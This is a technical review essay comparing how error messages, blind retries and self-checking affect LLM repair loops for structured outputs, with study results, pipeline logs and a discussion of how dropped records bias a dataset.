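Each round of a repair loop gives the model both an error message and another try, so a before-and-after study can't separate their effects. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2025), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, separated them on 100 block-stacking puzzles. GPT-4 solved 40 with a single answer and 87 when a checker rejected wrong plans and identified the first error, for up to 15 rounds. It solved 68 when the program only sent the original prompt again, up to 15 times, until the checker accepted a plan. The extra tries therefore produced more than half of the gain (28 of 47 puzzles).

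### What a fair test keeps equal

A fair test runs the same cases through several versions of the loop, called arms. The arms use the same model, first prompt, validator and retry limit, and differ only in what the model receives after a rejection. The retry limit must match because extra tries raise the success rate even without feedback. If each try succeeds 40% of the time, an arm with two tries succeeds on 64% of cases and an arm with three succeeds on 78%, a gain of 14 percentage points.

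Besides an equal budget, the blind arm needs a temperature above zero, or it will only repeat the rejected reply. Researchers can send the same rejected drafts to every arm so that none has the advantage of better first drafts by chance. They should also score the results with a stricter check than the one in the loop, so that false repairs do not count as successes.

Few experiments meet all of these conditions, and the ones below fall short in different places.

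### Four kinds of message in a text game

*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (Ray and Goyal, 2026) compared error messages in small adventure games generated by the program TextWorld. Each game had three rooms, four objects and a two-step quest. The model wrote a plan of up to four commands as JSON, and the game ran it from the beginning. If the plan failed, the model received feedback and wrote a new one, with at most four calls per game. Code decided whether a plan had won.

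They ran the same 50 games with two small open models, Qwen2.5-Coder 14B and Llama 3.1 8B, and four kinds of feedback. In one game, the model planned to go east, open a chest and take a spork, but the chest was already open. The four messages for that error were:

| Kind of message | Content |
|---|---|
| Bare | "Command 1 is not admissible in the current game state" |
| Location | An error label, the position `commands[1]` and the rejected command, `open chest` |
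| Full, as prose | The position, the rejected command and a list of commands the game allows at that point |
| Full, as JSON | The same information in named fields, plus the error label |

The bare message is easy to misread because the code counts from zero. "Command 1" is the second command, but a model that counts from one would look for the mistake in the first, "go east". The location message removes that ambiguity. The full messages also list up to 12 allowed commands, in the order the game returns them. With the full JSON message, the model changed its plan to go east, examine the chest and use the listed command `take spork from type 4 chest`, which won the game.

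This table shows the games won, out of 50 per arm:

| Message | Qwen, first call | Qwen, within four calls | Llama, first call | Llama, within four calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare | 8 | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Location | 11 | 18 | 8 | 9 |
| Full, as prose | 9 | 35 | 6 | 29 |
| Full, as JSON | 9 | 36 | 7 | 29 |

Compared with the bare message, the full JSON message raised the win rate by 44 percentage points for Qwen (95% confidence interval 28 to 60) and 42 for Llama (28 to 56). The arms had almost the same win rate on the first call, so nearly all of the difference arose in the retries. Qwen later won 14% of the games it had not won on its first call with the bare message, and 66% with the full JSON message. For Llama, the figures were 5% and 51%.

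The list of allowed commands accounts for most of this difference. The location message, which has everything except the list, did little better than the bare one. JSON had no clear advantage over prose. It needed fewer calls in total (130 against 147 for Qwen, 149 against 161 for Llama), but the JSON version also had the error label, so the format alone may not explain the lower count.

Extra calls did not make up for a poor message. Ray and Goyal varied the limit on 15 of the games:

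| Calls allowed | Qwen, bare | Qwen, full JSON | Llama, bare | Llama, full JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| 6 | 4 | 11 | 2 | 11 |
| 8 | 4 | 12 | 2 | 11 |

These runs had no randomness, which probably hurt the bare message most. But the ranking stayed the same when Qwen played 20 games three times with each type of message and some randomness (a temperature of 0.3). It won 17 of 60 with the bare message, 41 with prose and 44 with JSON.

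With the bare message, 35 of Qwen's 36 losses ended on a command the game did not allow, compared with 2 of 15 with the full prose message. The other 13 losses with the full message were most likely plans that used only allowed commands but failed to reach the goal. The better message therefore removed 33 losses that ended on a disallowed command, of which 21 became wins and 12 became legal plans that lost. For Llama, it removed 37, of which 21 became wins and 16 became legal plans that lost. Playing out the plans shows which ones lose, but a validator that checked only whether each command was allowed would have accepted all 33 of Qwen's and all 37 of Llama's as successful repairs.

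### A code test with nothing to repair

Ray and Goyal also ran a small experiment on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming tasks, to see what happens when the validator is weak. For each of 15 tasks, the loop ran one visible test. The full test suite stayed hidden and was used only for the final score.

Qwen's first program passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so the loop stopped after one call each time and never sent any feedback. Fourteen of the programs also passed the hidden tests. The visible test missed the one faulty program, so every arm finished with 14 of 15. Fifteen tasks are too few to estimate how often this happens, but a better error message cannot help with an error that no rule detects.

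More importantly, the main experiment has no blind arm. Even the weakest arm received an error message and its own rejected plan, so the results show that a full message beats a bare one but not whether it beats a fresh attempt. The researchers also put the name of the feedback policy in the first prompt, so the first calls were not strictly identical across arms.

The size of the effect may not carry over to records either. In a two-step quest, a list of 12 allowed commands probably often includes the next correct one. The nearest equivalent for structured outputs is an error message listing a field's permitted values, which the schema in the prompt usually already contains.

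### Messages that name the fix

Handschuh and colleagues ran a closer comparison, in which the rejected drafts were the same in both arms. A model had to turn a sentence of company policy into a rule in FrameX, a specialised rule language that is probably rare in most models' training data. A common mistake was to separate the parts of a rule with commas instead of semicolons. The original error message was "expected ';'". The improved one was an instruction to separate the parts with a semicolon, not a comma.

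The first repair succeeded in 5 of 10 runs with the original message and in 10 of 10 with the improved one. In a larger set of 36 drafts for 12 policies, messages that named the fix raised the number of successful repairs within two attempts from 8 of 15 to 14 of 15. These samples are small, but if the wording made no difference, differences this large would arise by chance only about 3 or 4 times in 100.

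Both messages mention the semicolon, and the better one also identifies the comma as the mistake. A parser reports what it expected where it stopped, which is often not where the mistake is. A short message can be enough when the fault is simple. In one recorded run, a draft lacked its final full stop, the message was "expected '.'", and the next draft passed every test.

Fan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation*, measured a much larger effect. They studied skills, which are written instructions that AI agents reuse for jobs such as deploying a service. A skill goes out of date when something it depends on changes, such as a package version or a web address. Their system, SkillGuard, identifies the assumption that no longer holds and asks a model to update the skill. They compared it with requests that contained other information:

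| Information in the request | Skills repaired | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Only that the skill is stale | 2 of 20 (10%) | 1 |
| A plain description of the change | 12 of 20 (60%) | 1 |
| SkillGuard's record of the failed assumption | 25 of 32 (78%) | 1 |
| A complete specification of the change | 25 of 32 (78%) | 3 |
| Self-refinement, in which the model revises its own output | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3 |

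SkillGuard's record contains the outdated assumption, the passage where it occurs and, where available, the old and new values. Its lead over a plain description could be chance (p = 0.21), but its lead over the vague request is unlikely to be. SkillGuard also drafts two candidate repairs and keeps the first that passes, so its single round can include two tries.

The vague request failed because a model cannot work out from the word "stale" which version number or address has replaced the old one. The test also favoured messages that contained the new value. When a single value had changed, the checker accepted a repair if the new value appeared in the text and the old one did not, so a model could pass by copying. The record was not enough when a change called for a different procedure, not just a new value. SkillGuard repaired none of three skills whose login method had changed.

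So the fall from 78% to 10% shows how much a model depends on facts found only in the error message. It is weaker evidence about errors the model could have found by rereading its prompt.

### Planning puzzles with a sound checker

Stechly and colleagues compared error messages with truly blind retries on four sets of 100 puzzles. In Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours each point in a network so that no two connected points match. In Blocksworld, it writes the steps for rearranging stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems but replaces the ordinary words with unrelated ones, so an action may be called "succumb".

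Code can check all four completely, so the validator was sound and the share of accepted answers equals accuracy. The feedback arms ran for up to 15 rounds, and each prompt contained all earlier answers and the feedback on them. The blind arms repeated the original prompt up to 15 or 25 times. These are the percentages of puzzles solved:

| | Single answer | Told only "wrong" | Told the first error | Told every error | Blind, 15 tries | Blind, 25 tries |
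|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 36 | 38 | – | 28 | 42 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 38 | 37 | 34 | 40 | 44 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 60 | 87 | 83 | 68 | 72 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 9 | 14 |

In Blocksworld, error messages identifying the first error beat 15 blind tries by 19 points, a gap too large to be chance with 100 puzzles. In graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld, error messages were no better than blind tries. In Game of 24, they led by 10 points, which could be chance.

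The two versions of Blocksworld have identical logic, and their error messages have the same form, for example that an action is impossible because its precondition does not hold. GPT-4 could use the messages about blocks on a table but not those about objects that "succumb". An accurate message is apparently not enough if the model cannot already reason about the subject.

More detail did not help either. Listing every error did slightly worse than giving only the first in all three puzzles where the researchers tried both, but each difference could be due to chance. These loops had 15 rounds, while many repair loops allow only two or three retries, so the results don't show that a validator can safely stop at its first error.

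The blind arms also used fewer input tokens, because their prompts stay the same length while a prompt with the full history grows every round. If a rejected answer and its feedback are together as long as the problem, 15 rounds with history require the model to process 120 times the length of the problem, compared with 25 times for 25 blind tries. With an equal token budget, blind retrying would do better than the 15-try column suggests.

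Retrying worked only because a sound checker picked out the correct answer. When Stechly and colleagues instead took the most common of 15 answers, GPT-4 solved 6%, 14%, 42% and 4% of the puzzles in the four sets, about the same as with a single answer. They used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and current models would presumably solve many more of these puzzles on the first attempt.

### Scheduling: what the reprompt should contain

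Gundawar and colleagues applied the same kind of loop to travel plans and meeting schedules. With up to ten rounds, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 56.1% to 83.3% on finding a meeting time and from 3.4% to 40.0% on planning trips through several cities. The baseline was a single answer, so these gains combine the effects of the extra tries and the error messages. They ran everything at temperature zero, where retrying without the error messages would have been pointless.

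They then varied the reprompt on the meeting task, using GPT-4o-mini and up to 50 rounds. A message that only rejected the proposed time and asked for another did consistently worse than one that named the specific conflicts. Naming only the first conflict worked about as well as listing them all, which matches the result from the puzzles.

They also tested how much of the history to include. Accuracy rose as the prompt included more rejected schedules, up to about ten, and then levelled off. Adding the criticism of each old schedule made no significant difference. For this task, a list of failed times was apparently enough, because each rejected time narrows the choice. Removing duplicates from the list made the results worse, for reasons that are less clear.

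Two other changes gave larger gains than any wording of the message:

- In the travel task, the first prompt contains a long list of hotels, flights and restaurants. The researchers deleted an accommodation option from the prompt once a check had ruled it out, such as a flat with a minimum stay of seven nights for a five-day visit. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 21.1% to 36.1%. GPT-4o-mini gained almost nothing (12.2% to 12.7%).
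- In the meeting task, they asked for several schedules at a time and explored each one further. After ten rounds, GPT-4o-mini reached 87.4%, up from 61.6%. This arm checked many more candidates than the ordinary loop, so most of the gain may come from the number of tries.

Deleting options that cannot work has the same effect as listing the allowed commands in the text games. Both reduce the set of answers the model has to choose from, whereas an ordinary error message rules out only the model's last answer.

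### Two results in favour of silent retries

In *Prompt2Craft*, feedback seemed to do worse than no feedback at all. Isume, Kiyokawa and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt2Craft*, gave OpenAI's o4-mini a photo of an object, such as a scooter, and a list of 41 kinds of blocks and cylinders. The model had to design a version of the object from these parts, as a JSON record in a fixed format. Code checked the format, then whether any parts overlapped, and finally whether the design worked in a physics simulation. For a scooter, that meant that it could roll. The test used 800 photos of eight kinds of object:

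| Arm | Designs that passed |
|---|---|
| No retry | 507 (63.4%) |
| Up to two blind retries | 680 (85.0%) |
| One retry with feedback, for format and overlap errors | 606 (75.8%) |
| The same, plus one retry with feedback after a failed simulation | 617 (77.1%) |

As Isume and colleagues point out, the arms had unequal retry budgets. Most failures were overlaps, and a design that still had an overlap after one retry with feedback was not retried again, while the blind arm could try twice.

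The published counts allow a rough comparison per retry. Of the 293 designs that failed at first, 258 had format or overlap errors, and one retry with feedback repaired 99 of these, or 38%. Two blind retries cut the 293 failures to 120, equivalent to each retry repairing 36% of the remaining failures. The two methods were therefore about equally effective per call. The first blind retry probably repaired somewhat more than 36% and the second somewhat less, since the harder designs were left, but the paper does not give the result after the first. The experiment therefore shows that feedback added little or nothing, not that it did harm.

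Isume and colleagues hypothesize that a model that has seen its failed design stays too close to it, even when the prompt asks for a new plan from scratch. Results per call were roughly equal, so any such effect was probably small.

*Failing to Explore* found that silent retries worked better than feedback on search tasks, but it is weaker evidence. The rejected replies were illegal moves, such as asking for the value of a tree node that was not next to any node the model had already visited.

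The paper gives no figures for the comparison. Models got at most five attempts with feedback, and only after 20 retries without it had failed, so feedback was tried only on the episodes that were hardest to rescue. The researchers had also noticed that models struggled to work out which points they could legally visit, and gave them a list after every move, so an explanation of the rule could add almost nothing.

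The same paper has better evidence for starting afresh, though on a different problem. A model had 48 queries to find the highest value in a hidden landscape or tree. On the tree, nine of ten model versions did better with the best result from four separate runs of 12 queries than with one run of 48, and the tenth did equally well. In theory a single run can do anything that four runs can, so the long history must have made the models do worse. Replacing the history with a short summary every few moves also helped Qwen2.5 7B, the only model tested this way, in all three tasks. A repair loop with many rounds might benefit from the same treatment, but nobody has tested that here.

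### When the model is its own checker

Some loops have no validator and ask the model to find its own mistakes. Stechly and colleagues tested this on the four puzzle sets, with GPT-4 as both author and checker:

| | Single answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Correct answers that GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 213 of 1,029 (21%) |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 113 of 118 (96%) |
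| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 24 of 155 (15%) |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 100 of 103 (97%) |

The damage came mainly from false alarms. In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected nearly every correct solution, replaced it with another, and often had a worse one when the rounds ran out. Its criticisms mentioned connections that were not in the network and colours the points did not have. In Game of 24, the researchers asked it to calculate the result before judging. Given only correct expressions, it calculated 24 for 81.6% of them but accepted only 79.1%, so it rejected some it had just calculated correctly.

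Self-checking helped in Blocksworld, where false alarms were least common, but it reached only 55%, compared with 68% for a blind retry with the external checker. A weak checker can cancel the advantage of extra tries because it doesn't reliably stop the loop at a correct answer.

Two early papers from 2023, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion*, reported that models improved their answers by criticising them. Huang and colleagues challenged these findings the same year in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*. As Handschuh and colleagues summarise it, accuracy fell when models corrected themselves without an outside signal, and the reported gains depended on loops that stopped as soon as the answer was known to be right. Such a loop has a perfect validator, and the puzzle results show that a perfect validator improves accuracy even when the model gets no criticism.

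### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree less than they seem to, because much of the difference in their results depends on whether the error message contains information the model did not already have. A model may be unable to produce a new version number, the separator in an unfamiliar language or the exact commands a game accepts, however often it tries. In graph colouring, by contrast, the message identifies a connection that is already in the prompt. The before-and-after studies fit this pattern. In Kiecker and colleagues' study, the first repair brought a large gain only when the model had not seen the tests its code had to pass until it received the error message.

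The success rate of blind retries matters just as much. If one blind retry repairs 36% of the remaining failures, as in the craft designs, two repair 59%, and an error message can add little to that. In the text games, Llama repaired only 5% of its failed plans in three further calls with the bare message, so a good message could make a large difference. Blind retries work well when many answers are acceptable and the model varies its replies. They work poorly at low temperatures and when the model lacks a necessary fact.

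The kind of repair may also matter. A faulty step in a Blocksworld plan can often be fixed without changing the rest of the plan, but moving one shelf in a bookcase may make it overlap another, and recolouring one point may cause a clash elsewhere. This would explain why pointing to the first error helped with Blocksworld but not in the other cases, though none of the experiments tested it directly.

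It is unclear whether seeing its rejected reply makes the model's next answer worse. The craft and search studies suggest that it might. But the four puzzle sets showed no consistent difference. GPT-4 scored 36%, 38%, 60% and 10% when shown all its failed answers with only the word "wrong", and 28%, 40%, 68% and 9% on blind tries. In the meeting task, accuracy improved when the prompt included more rejected schedules. None of these studies tested all four combinations of showing or hiding the rejected reply and the error message, which would be needed to settle the question.

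None of them used records extracted from text either, so applying their results to an order form is a guess. For the date "12 March", the message adds little to a schema that already contains the pattern, and a blind retry with some randomness might do as well. For the missing cables, the message that the count and the list disagree resembles the location message in the text games, because it points to the problem without supplying the answer. It also makes the false repair possible, because without the message nothing prompts the model to change the count to fit the list.

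A developer can run the missing experiment on 100 real rejected replies. The developer sends each reply back once with the error message, resends the original request once without it at a temperature above zero, and compares both results with the source. If the two arms repair 50% and 70%, a sample of 100 will show the difference clearly. Detecting a gap between 50% and 55% would take about 1,600 rejected replies per arm, and a difference that small may not justify the longer prompts.

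## Records of loops in use: where repairs stall and what happens next

Few developers run a blind arm, but any repair loop can log each reply, the rules it broke and what the model returned next. The log shows which errors disappear after one reprompt, which survive every retry, and how many requests each finished record takes.

A record of a loop in use cannot show what would have happened without the error message, because the program sent one after every rejection. Success rates in later rounds are also hard to interpret because only requests that have already failed several times get that far. A low rate on the third retry may mean that the requests are hard rather than that the messages are bad.

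### Nine models in one pipeline

Verma's October 2026 study analyses such a log. The model in the pipeline answers a question in three steps. It lists the people, places and other entities in the question, collects facts about them, and writes an answer with a confidence score. Each step has its own schema, and a reply must pass before the next step starts. A rejected reply goes into the repair loop, and if the fourth attempt at a step fails, the run ends without an answer.

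The questions came from HotpotQA, which has general-knowledge questions that each need several facts, and FinanceBench, which has questions about company finances. Verma ran the pipeline 973 times with nine OpenAI and Anthropic models, which took 3,997 attempts. The validator rejected 1,126 of them (28.2%).

The loop's final results were good. Of the 704 steps that failed on the first attempt, 679 (96%) passed later. But Verma acknowledges that the study had no blind arm.

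Verma's code gave each rejected reply one label:

| Error | Replies | Type |
|---|---|---|
| JSON inside a code fence | 681 | Format |
| Length outside its limits | 263 | Quantity |
| Identifier that breaks its pattern | 126 | Format |
| A copy of the schema instead of a filled-in record | 38 | Format |
| Prose before the JSON | 9 | Format |
| Value outside a fixed list | 8 | Format |
| Empty reply | 1 | Format |

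By these labels, 263 replies had quantity errors and 863 had format errors. The two categories overlap more than the table shows, because the pattern for identifiers includes a length limit. In one set of runs, two GPT-5.6 models wrote eight faulty identifiers, of which four started with a digit and four were too long. Some of the 126 pattern errors are therefore quantity errors. Verma recommends putting length limits in a separate rule, since an engineer who sees a pattern error will probably change the permitted characters, which doesn't fix an identifier that is too long.

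The log records no logical conflicts. Four rules compared fields: the main entity had to appear in the list of entities, two counts had to match their lists, and the confidence score had to match its category. Pydantic applies such rules only to replies that have passed every field rule, which 2,875 did and 1,122 did not. When Verma later removed the code fences and validated the contents, 327 of those 1,122 passed every rule. Nobody checked the cross-field values of the remaining 800 or so.

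The rules were also easy to satisfy because the lists had at most eight items and the prompt stated all four rules. A long order whose lines must add up to a total is a harder test, so the zero result doesn't justify leaving out cross-field rules.

### Errors under the code fence

Claude Haiku 4.5 produced 878 of the 1,126 failures, and without it the failure rate drops from 28.2% to 9.3%. The prompt required only JSON, with no code fences, but Haiku put all 475 of its first replies in a fence, so the first error message reported only invalid JSON.

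Verma then removed the fences from all 681 wrapped replies and validated the contents. Only 327 (48.0%) were valid. Of the other 354, 327 broke a length limit, 26 broke a pattern and one lacked a required field. Two models had used fences. The contents were valid in 37 of Claude Sonnet 5's 41 wrapped replies, but in only 290 of Haiku's 640.

Counting hidden length violations as well as visible ones raises the total from 263 to 590, more than half of all rejected replies. A developer who reads only the labels would see a problem with fences but miss a length problem of nearly the same size.

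The hidden errors also used up retries. The program sent 1,101 error messages in total, and 354 of them (32.2%) reported only a parse error although the reply broke another rule as well. Verma's totals make it possible to work out what happened to Haiku's 475 steps round by round:

| Attempt | Replies | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 475 | 0 | 475 fenced, 214 of them with another error inside |
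| 2 | 475 | 240 | 165 fenced, 136 of them with another error inside; 70 unfenced |
| 3 | 235 | 91 | 144 with a length violation |
| 4 | 144 | 120 | 24 with a length violation |

The loop eventually repaired 451 of the 475 steps. The 24 that it did not repair all ended on a length limit, and 23 of them were in the fact-collecting step. Their histories are almost identical:

1. The first reply has a fence around it and contains a text that is too long. The program reports invalid JSON.
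2. The second reply has the same two faults and gets the same kind of message.
3. The third reply has no fence, so the validator can finally measure the text. The program reports the length violation for the first time.
4. The fourth reply is still too long, and the retry budget is spent.

In 23 of the 24 cases, the model received the length error once. In the other case, it received the error twice because the fence disappeared a round earlier. The field that was too long at the end had been too long in every attempt.

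Removing the fence with a few lines of code would have made 261 of the first replies valid without another request. The reprompt about invalid JSON took 475 requests and produced slightly fewer valid replies, 240. Verma cautions that recalculating stored replies is not the same as rerunning the pipeline with the fence removed, because later steps would have received different inputs.

Haiku could also usually shorten a text once the message included the limit. All 144 reprompts before the fourth attempt reported a length violation, and 120 of the replies passed. Verma therefore proposes removing the fence before validating the contents, so that the first message reports the real violation. The 24 failed steps would then have received three messages about length instead of one or two.

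Verma did not test this proposal and does not claim it would reduce retries. The 120 repairs are encouraging and fit the experiments in which messages that supplied missing information helped most, but no arm retried without the length message. The 24 texts that stayed too long may also have been the hardest to shorten.

Hidden errors also distorted Verma's comparison of prompts. When a new prompt showed Haiku one correct and one incorrect example of the format, the share of fenced replies fell from 49.0% to 25.0%, while the share labelled as length violations rose from 14.4% to 22.7%. Including length violations hidden by fences, the share was 37.8% with the old prompt and 36.9% with the new one, so they had not become more common. The test of the new prompt covered only 176 attempts, against 1,066 for the old one, and did not use matched questions, so Verma draws no conclusion about which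 prompt is better.

### Limits just below what the model writes

A length error may mean that the limit is badly chosen. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed 28 of 178 attempts, 18 of them because the text was slightly over its limit. Eight notes with a limit of 250 characters had between 251 and 315. The other ten texts had a limit of 400: nine were answers of 417 to 500 characters, and one was a fact of 480.

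Verma raised the three limits to 1,000, 1,200 and 800 characters and revalidated the same 178 replies. Failures fell from 28 to 10, and no valid reply became invalid. Since the replies were the same, the old limits alone had caused the other 18 failures. In new runs with the higher limits, 24 of 324 attempts failed (7.4%, down from 15.7%), none because of length.

Verma advises measuring how long a model's texts usually are before setting a limit. This works only if the limit can be changed. If a database column holds at most 250 characters, the options are to retry more times, set a shorter target in the prompt, or cut the text in code.

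Length is hard for both people and models to judge by reading. To test the labels, Verma sorted 100 rejected replies by hand without seeing the code's decisions, and agreed with the code on only 69. In 18 of the 31 disagreements, Verma could not confirm a length violation that the validator had measured. Few people can tell 417 characters from 400 by eye, and the screen also cut long replies in the middle, which probably made length harder to judge.

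### What a finished run costs

A run needs at least three requests, one per step. The table gives the number that each model used per completed run, including the requests spent on runs that never finished:

| Model | Attempts rejected | Most common error | Runs completed | Requests per completed run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.1% | Code fence | 142 of 166 | 9.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 21.4% | Code fence | 82 of 82 | 3.82 |
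| GPT-4o | 16.0% | Copy of the schema | 70 of 70 | 3.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% | Length | 50 of 50 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% | Identifier pattern | 69 of 70 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 5.3% | Identifier pattern | 84 of 84 | 3.17 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% | Length | 84 of 84 | 3.15 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.1% | Identifier pattern | 85 of 85 | 3.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.5% | Identifier pattern | 82 of 82 | 3.11 |

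Haiku used three times the minimum number of requests. This ratio understates its total usage, because the program kept every rejected reply and error in the conversation, which made later requests longer. If the program had removed the code fences itself, it would have saved at least 261 of Haiku's 1,329 requests.

A model can complete 100% of its tasks and still need many repairs, and similar rejection rates can have different causes. GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o all had between 13.6% and 16.0% of their attempts rejected, but a looser pattern would help only GPT-4o mini, higher limits only Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a clearer explanation of the schema only GPT-4o. The causes can also vary with the subject of the questions. Sonnet 5 failed about 21% of the time on both HotpotQA and FinanceBench, but code fences accounted for 81.4% of its failures on HotpotQA and only 25.0% on FinanceBench.

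GPT-4o mini's one incomplete run ended after the model broke the same rule three times in a row. The rule required the identifiers that support the answer to match a pattern. The prompt did not contain this rule, but each error message gave the required pattern.

Verma lists several limitations. The schemas were Verma's own, and another developer's limits and patterns would produce a different mix of errors. The questions were the first in each dataset, not a random sample. Some models ran at temperature zero and others at their default settings. Verma also did not check whether any answer was right, so "completed" means only that all three replies passed.

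### Leaving out one field

Verma's pipeline returned nothing when a step used up its retries, which is reasonable for a test. A project that builds a dataset has to decide how to handle the missing output.

*Agentic induction of common data elements and information extraction* (Reichenpfader, Appiagyei and colleagues, 2026) used an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, to extract 53 facts from each of 24,588 short case reports about sarcoma, a rare group of cancers. Each fact had its own request, about 1.3 million in all. The validator required a label from the permitted list and a quotation that occurred in the report. It returned each rejected answer to the model with the error, for up to three attempts. If none passed, the program omitted the field, kept the rest of the record and logged the last error.

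This happened for 6,287 facts, or 0.5%. The logged errors were:

| Last error | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The quotation was not in the report | 60.9% |
| The label was not on the list | 24.3% |
| The label seemed to contain several answers | 8.8% |
| The quotation was missing | 5.9% |

About 0.5% of fields failed, but the failures were spread over 5,106 reports (20.8%), close to the 23% that independent failures would produce. A pipeline that dropped every report with a failed field would have lost a fifth of its reports, whereas dropping only the failed fields would have lost very little data.

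The 0.5% failure rate understates how often non-empty answers failed, because its denominator includes empty answers, which the validator accepts without a quotation. In a sample of 100 reports, only 21% of the facts had an answer. If that holds for the whole collection, roughly 2% of the non-empty answers failed.

Some failures may come from the rules themselves. The check for several answers in one label rejected any label containing "and", "or", a comma or a slash. It would reject "head and neck", an ordinary name for a part of the body, on every retry. Reichenpfader and colleagues told the model to keep the names of body sites intact, but the code made no exception for them.

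Their log separates failed extractions from facts that the report never mentions, which the program stored as "unknown" or as an empty list. The summary statistics combine the two, and the researchers note that an empty field there can mean either.

### Discarding values and records

The loop in *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* sends the error history back to the model for up to three retries, but two later checks delete data instead of reprompting. One, a grounding check, removes any number that does not occur in the source paper, allowing for rounding and different units.

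The other check compares a solar cell's reported efficiency with the value calculated from its current density, voltage and fill factor, a measure of how close the cell comes to its ideal power output. Under standard light, a cell with 25 milliamperes per square centimetre, 1.1 volts and a fill factor of 80% has an efficiency of 25 × 1.1 × 80 / 100 = 22%. If the reported and calculated efficiencies differ by more than 0.2 percentage points, the pipeline discards the device.

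This check is useful because papers often describe several cells, and a model can combine the voltage of one with the current of another. Of the 4,279 devices the model extracted, 99.6% satisfied the formula, compared with 82.2% of 40,640 devices in an older database compiled by hand. The comparison favors the model because the automatic pipeline had already discarded devices that failed. The paper's account of the loop gives no count of extractions that used up all their retries.

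Deletion suits a database whose users would rather have a gap than a wrong number, but it would be a bad policy for the shop, because a customer whose order was discarded would receive nothing.

### Giving the case to a person

Price, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *HUGO-CS*, did not use a repair loop at all. They built a dataset on cold spraying, a process that fires metal powder at a surface fast enough for it to stick. OpenAI's o4-mini extracted up to 144 features of each experiment from the research literature, and people relabelled the papers where the result looked risky. Extraction took the model 2.4 minutes per paper on average and took a person 91 minutes, so the researchers needed rules for choosing the papers:

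| Reason for relabelling | Papers | Experiments added | Experiments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply was not valid JSON | 37 | 261 | 0 |
| Fields were missing or unexpected | 40 | 122 | 68 |
| Values were unusual | 32 | 54 | 13 |
| Results were probably only in figures | 69 | 554 | 9 |

Code handled the easiest cases first. If the model had written `Laser_PWR_Value` instead of the schema's `Laser_Power_Value`, the code could correct it by comparing the two names. After this step, 36 papers needed no further work.

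A retry would probably have failed again for some of the 37 unreadable replies, because they had reached the model's maximum output length and stopped in the middle of a record. The same request would tend to reach the same limit, so the remedy is to split the task rather than explain the error to the model.

People can also recognise when a flagged value is correct, whereas a rule that deletes flagged values would remove it. One paper on pure aluminium reported that a sample stretched by 60.3% before breaking, while the dataset average for the material was 4.7%. Price and colleagues checked the value and kept it because the model had copied it correctly and an extra processing step explained it.

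### Falling back on prepared text

In *AnchorSIPS*, Oliveira, Fong and colleagues (2026) always have something to substitute when a repair fails. They produced 10,000 artificial interviews of the kind clinicians use to assess psychosis risk. Code sets each patient's symptoms and the intended meaning of every answer in advance, and the model, gpt-oss-120b, only puts the answers into words.

If an answer is too vague, too short or cut off, the program prompts the model once more, with an added instruction to be concrete. If the second answer also fails, the program inserts the planned answer. A validator then checks the whole interview for errors such as a "no" where the patient should have confirmed a symptom. The program repairs only the faulty answer, and uses the planned text if the model's correction is empty or unchanged.

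No interview is lost this way, and the labels stay correct because they come from the planned text. The method works only because the program has the correct answer before it prompts the model. A program that reads a customer's message has no such text to fall back on, and any default value it used instead would be made up.

The fallback may still change what the dataset contains. Oliveira and colleagues made 35.1% of the interviews vague and 30.6% guarded to test whether a model can cope with patients who reveal little. A check for vagueness is most likely to reject answers in those interviews, and the planned text that replaces them is plainer, which would make the hardest cases somewhat easier. They do not report how many answers came from the fallback, so the size of the effect is unknown.

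### How dropped cases distort the data

Dropping failed records usually changes the makeup of a dataset as well as its size, because failures are rarely random. Long texts break length limits, long lists run out of space, and unusual cases fall outside lists of permitted values.

Suppose the shop receives 80 small orders worth €50 on average and 20 large ones worth €300, so the overall average is €100. The loop handles every small order but fails on half of the large ones, and the program drops those 10. The average of the remaining 90 is about €78. The loop succeeds on 90% of orders and every remaining record may be correct, but the shop now underestimates its average order by more than a fifth.

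The cold-spray dataset shows the same pattern in real data. Of the 37 papers with unreadable replies, 33 contained a total of 261 usable experiments, or 7.9 per paper, compared with 3.9 across the whole dataset. If Price and colleagues had skipped those papers, they would have lost 3% of the sources and 6% of the experiments, mostly from the largest studies.

Rules that discard records can produce a similar bias. When the data extracted for a solar cell failed the efficiency formula, the pipeline had nearly always misread the light intensity, so it was most likely to discard cells measured under unusual light. The pipeline also discards any device with an efficiency of 27.5% or more, to keep out cells of a different design. This rule would also discard a cell of the right design that reached 27.5%, even though the database is meant to track progress in the field.

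A log can contain the same bias. Of the 166 runs with Haiku in Verma's study, 23 ended in the second step, where facts are collected, so only 143 reached the final step. Any error rate for the final step therefore covers only the runs that got through the second. Verma notes that only the first step allows a comparison without this bias.

Developers can easily calculate how far dropped cases could skew a result. Suppose 5% of the cases in a medical dataset were dropped, and 48% of the rest report that the cancer had spread. The true share is then between 45.6%, if the cancer had spread in none of the dropped cases, and 50.6%, if it had spread in all of them. Narrowing that range requires information about the dropped cases. The program always has the input, so a developer can compare the length, source and date of dropped and kept cases, and have a person complete a random sample of the dropped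 ones.

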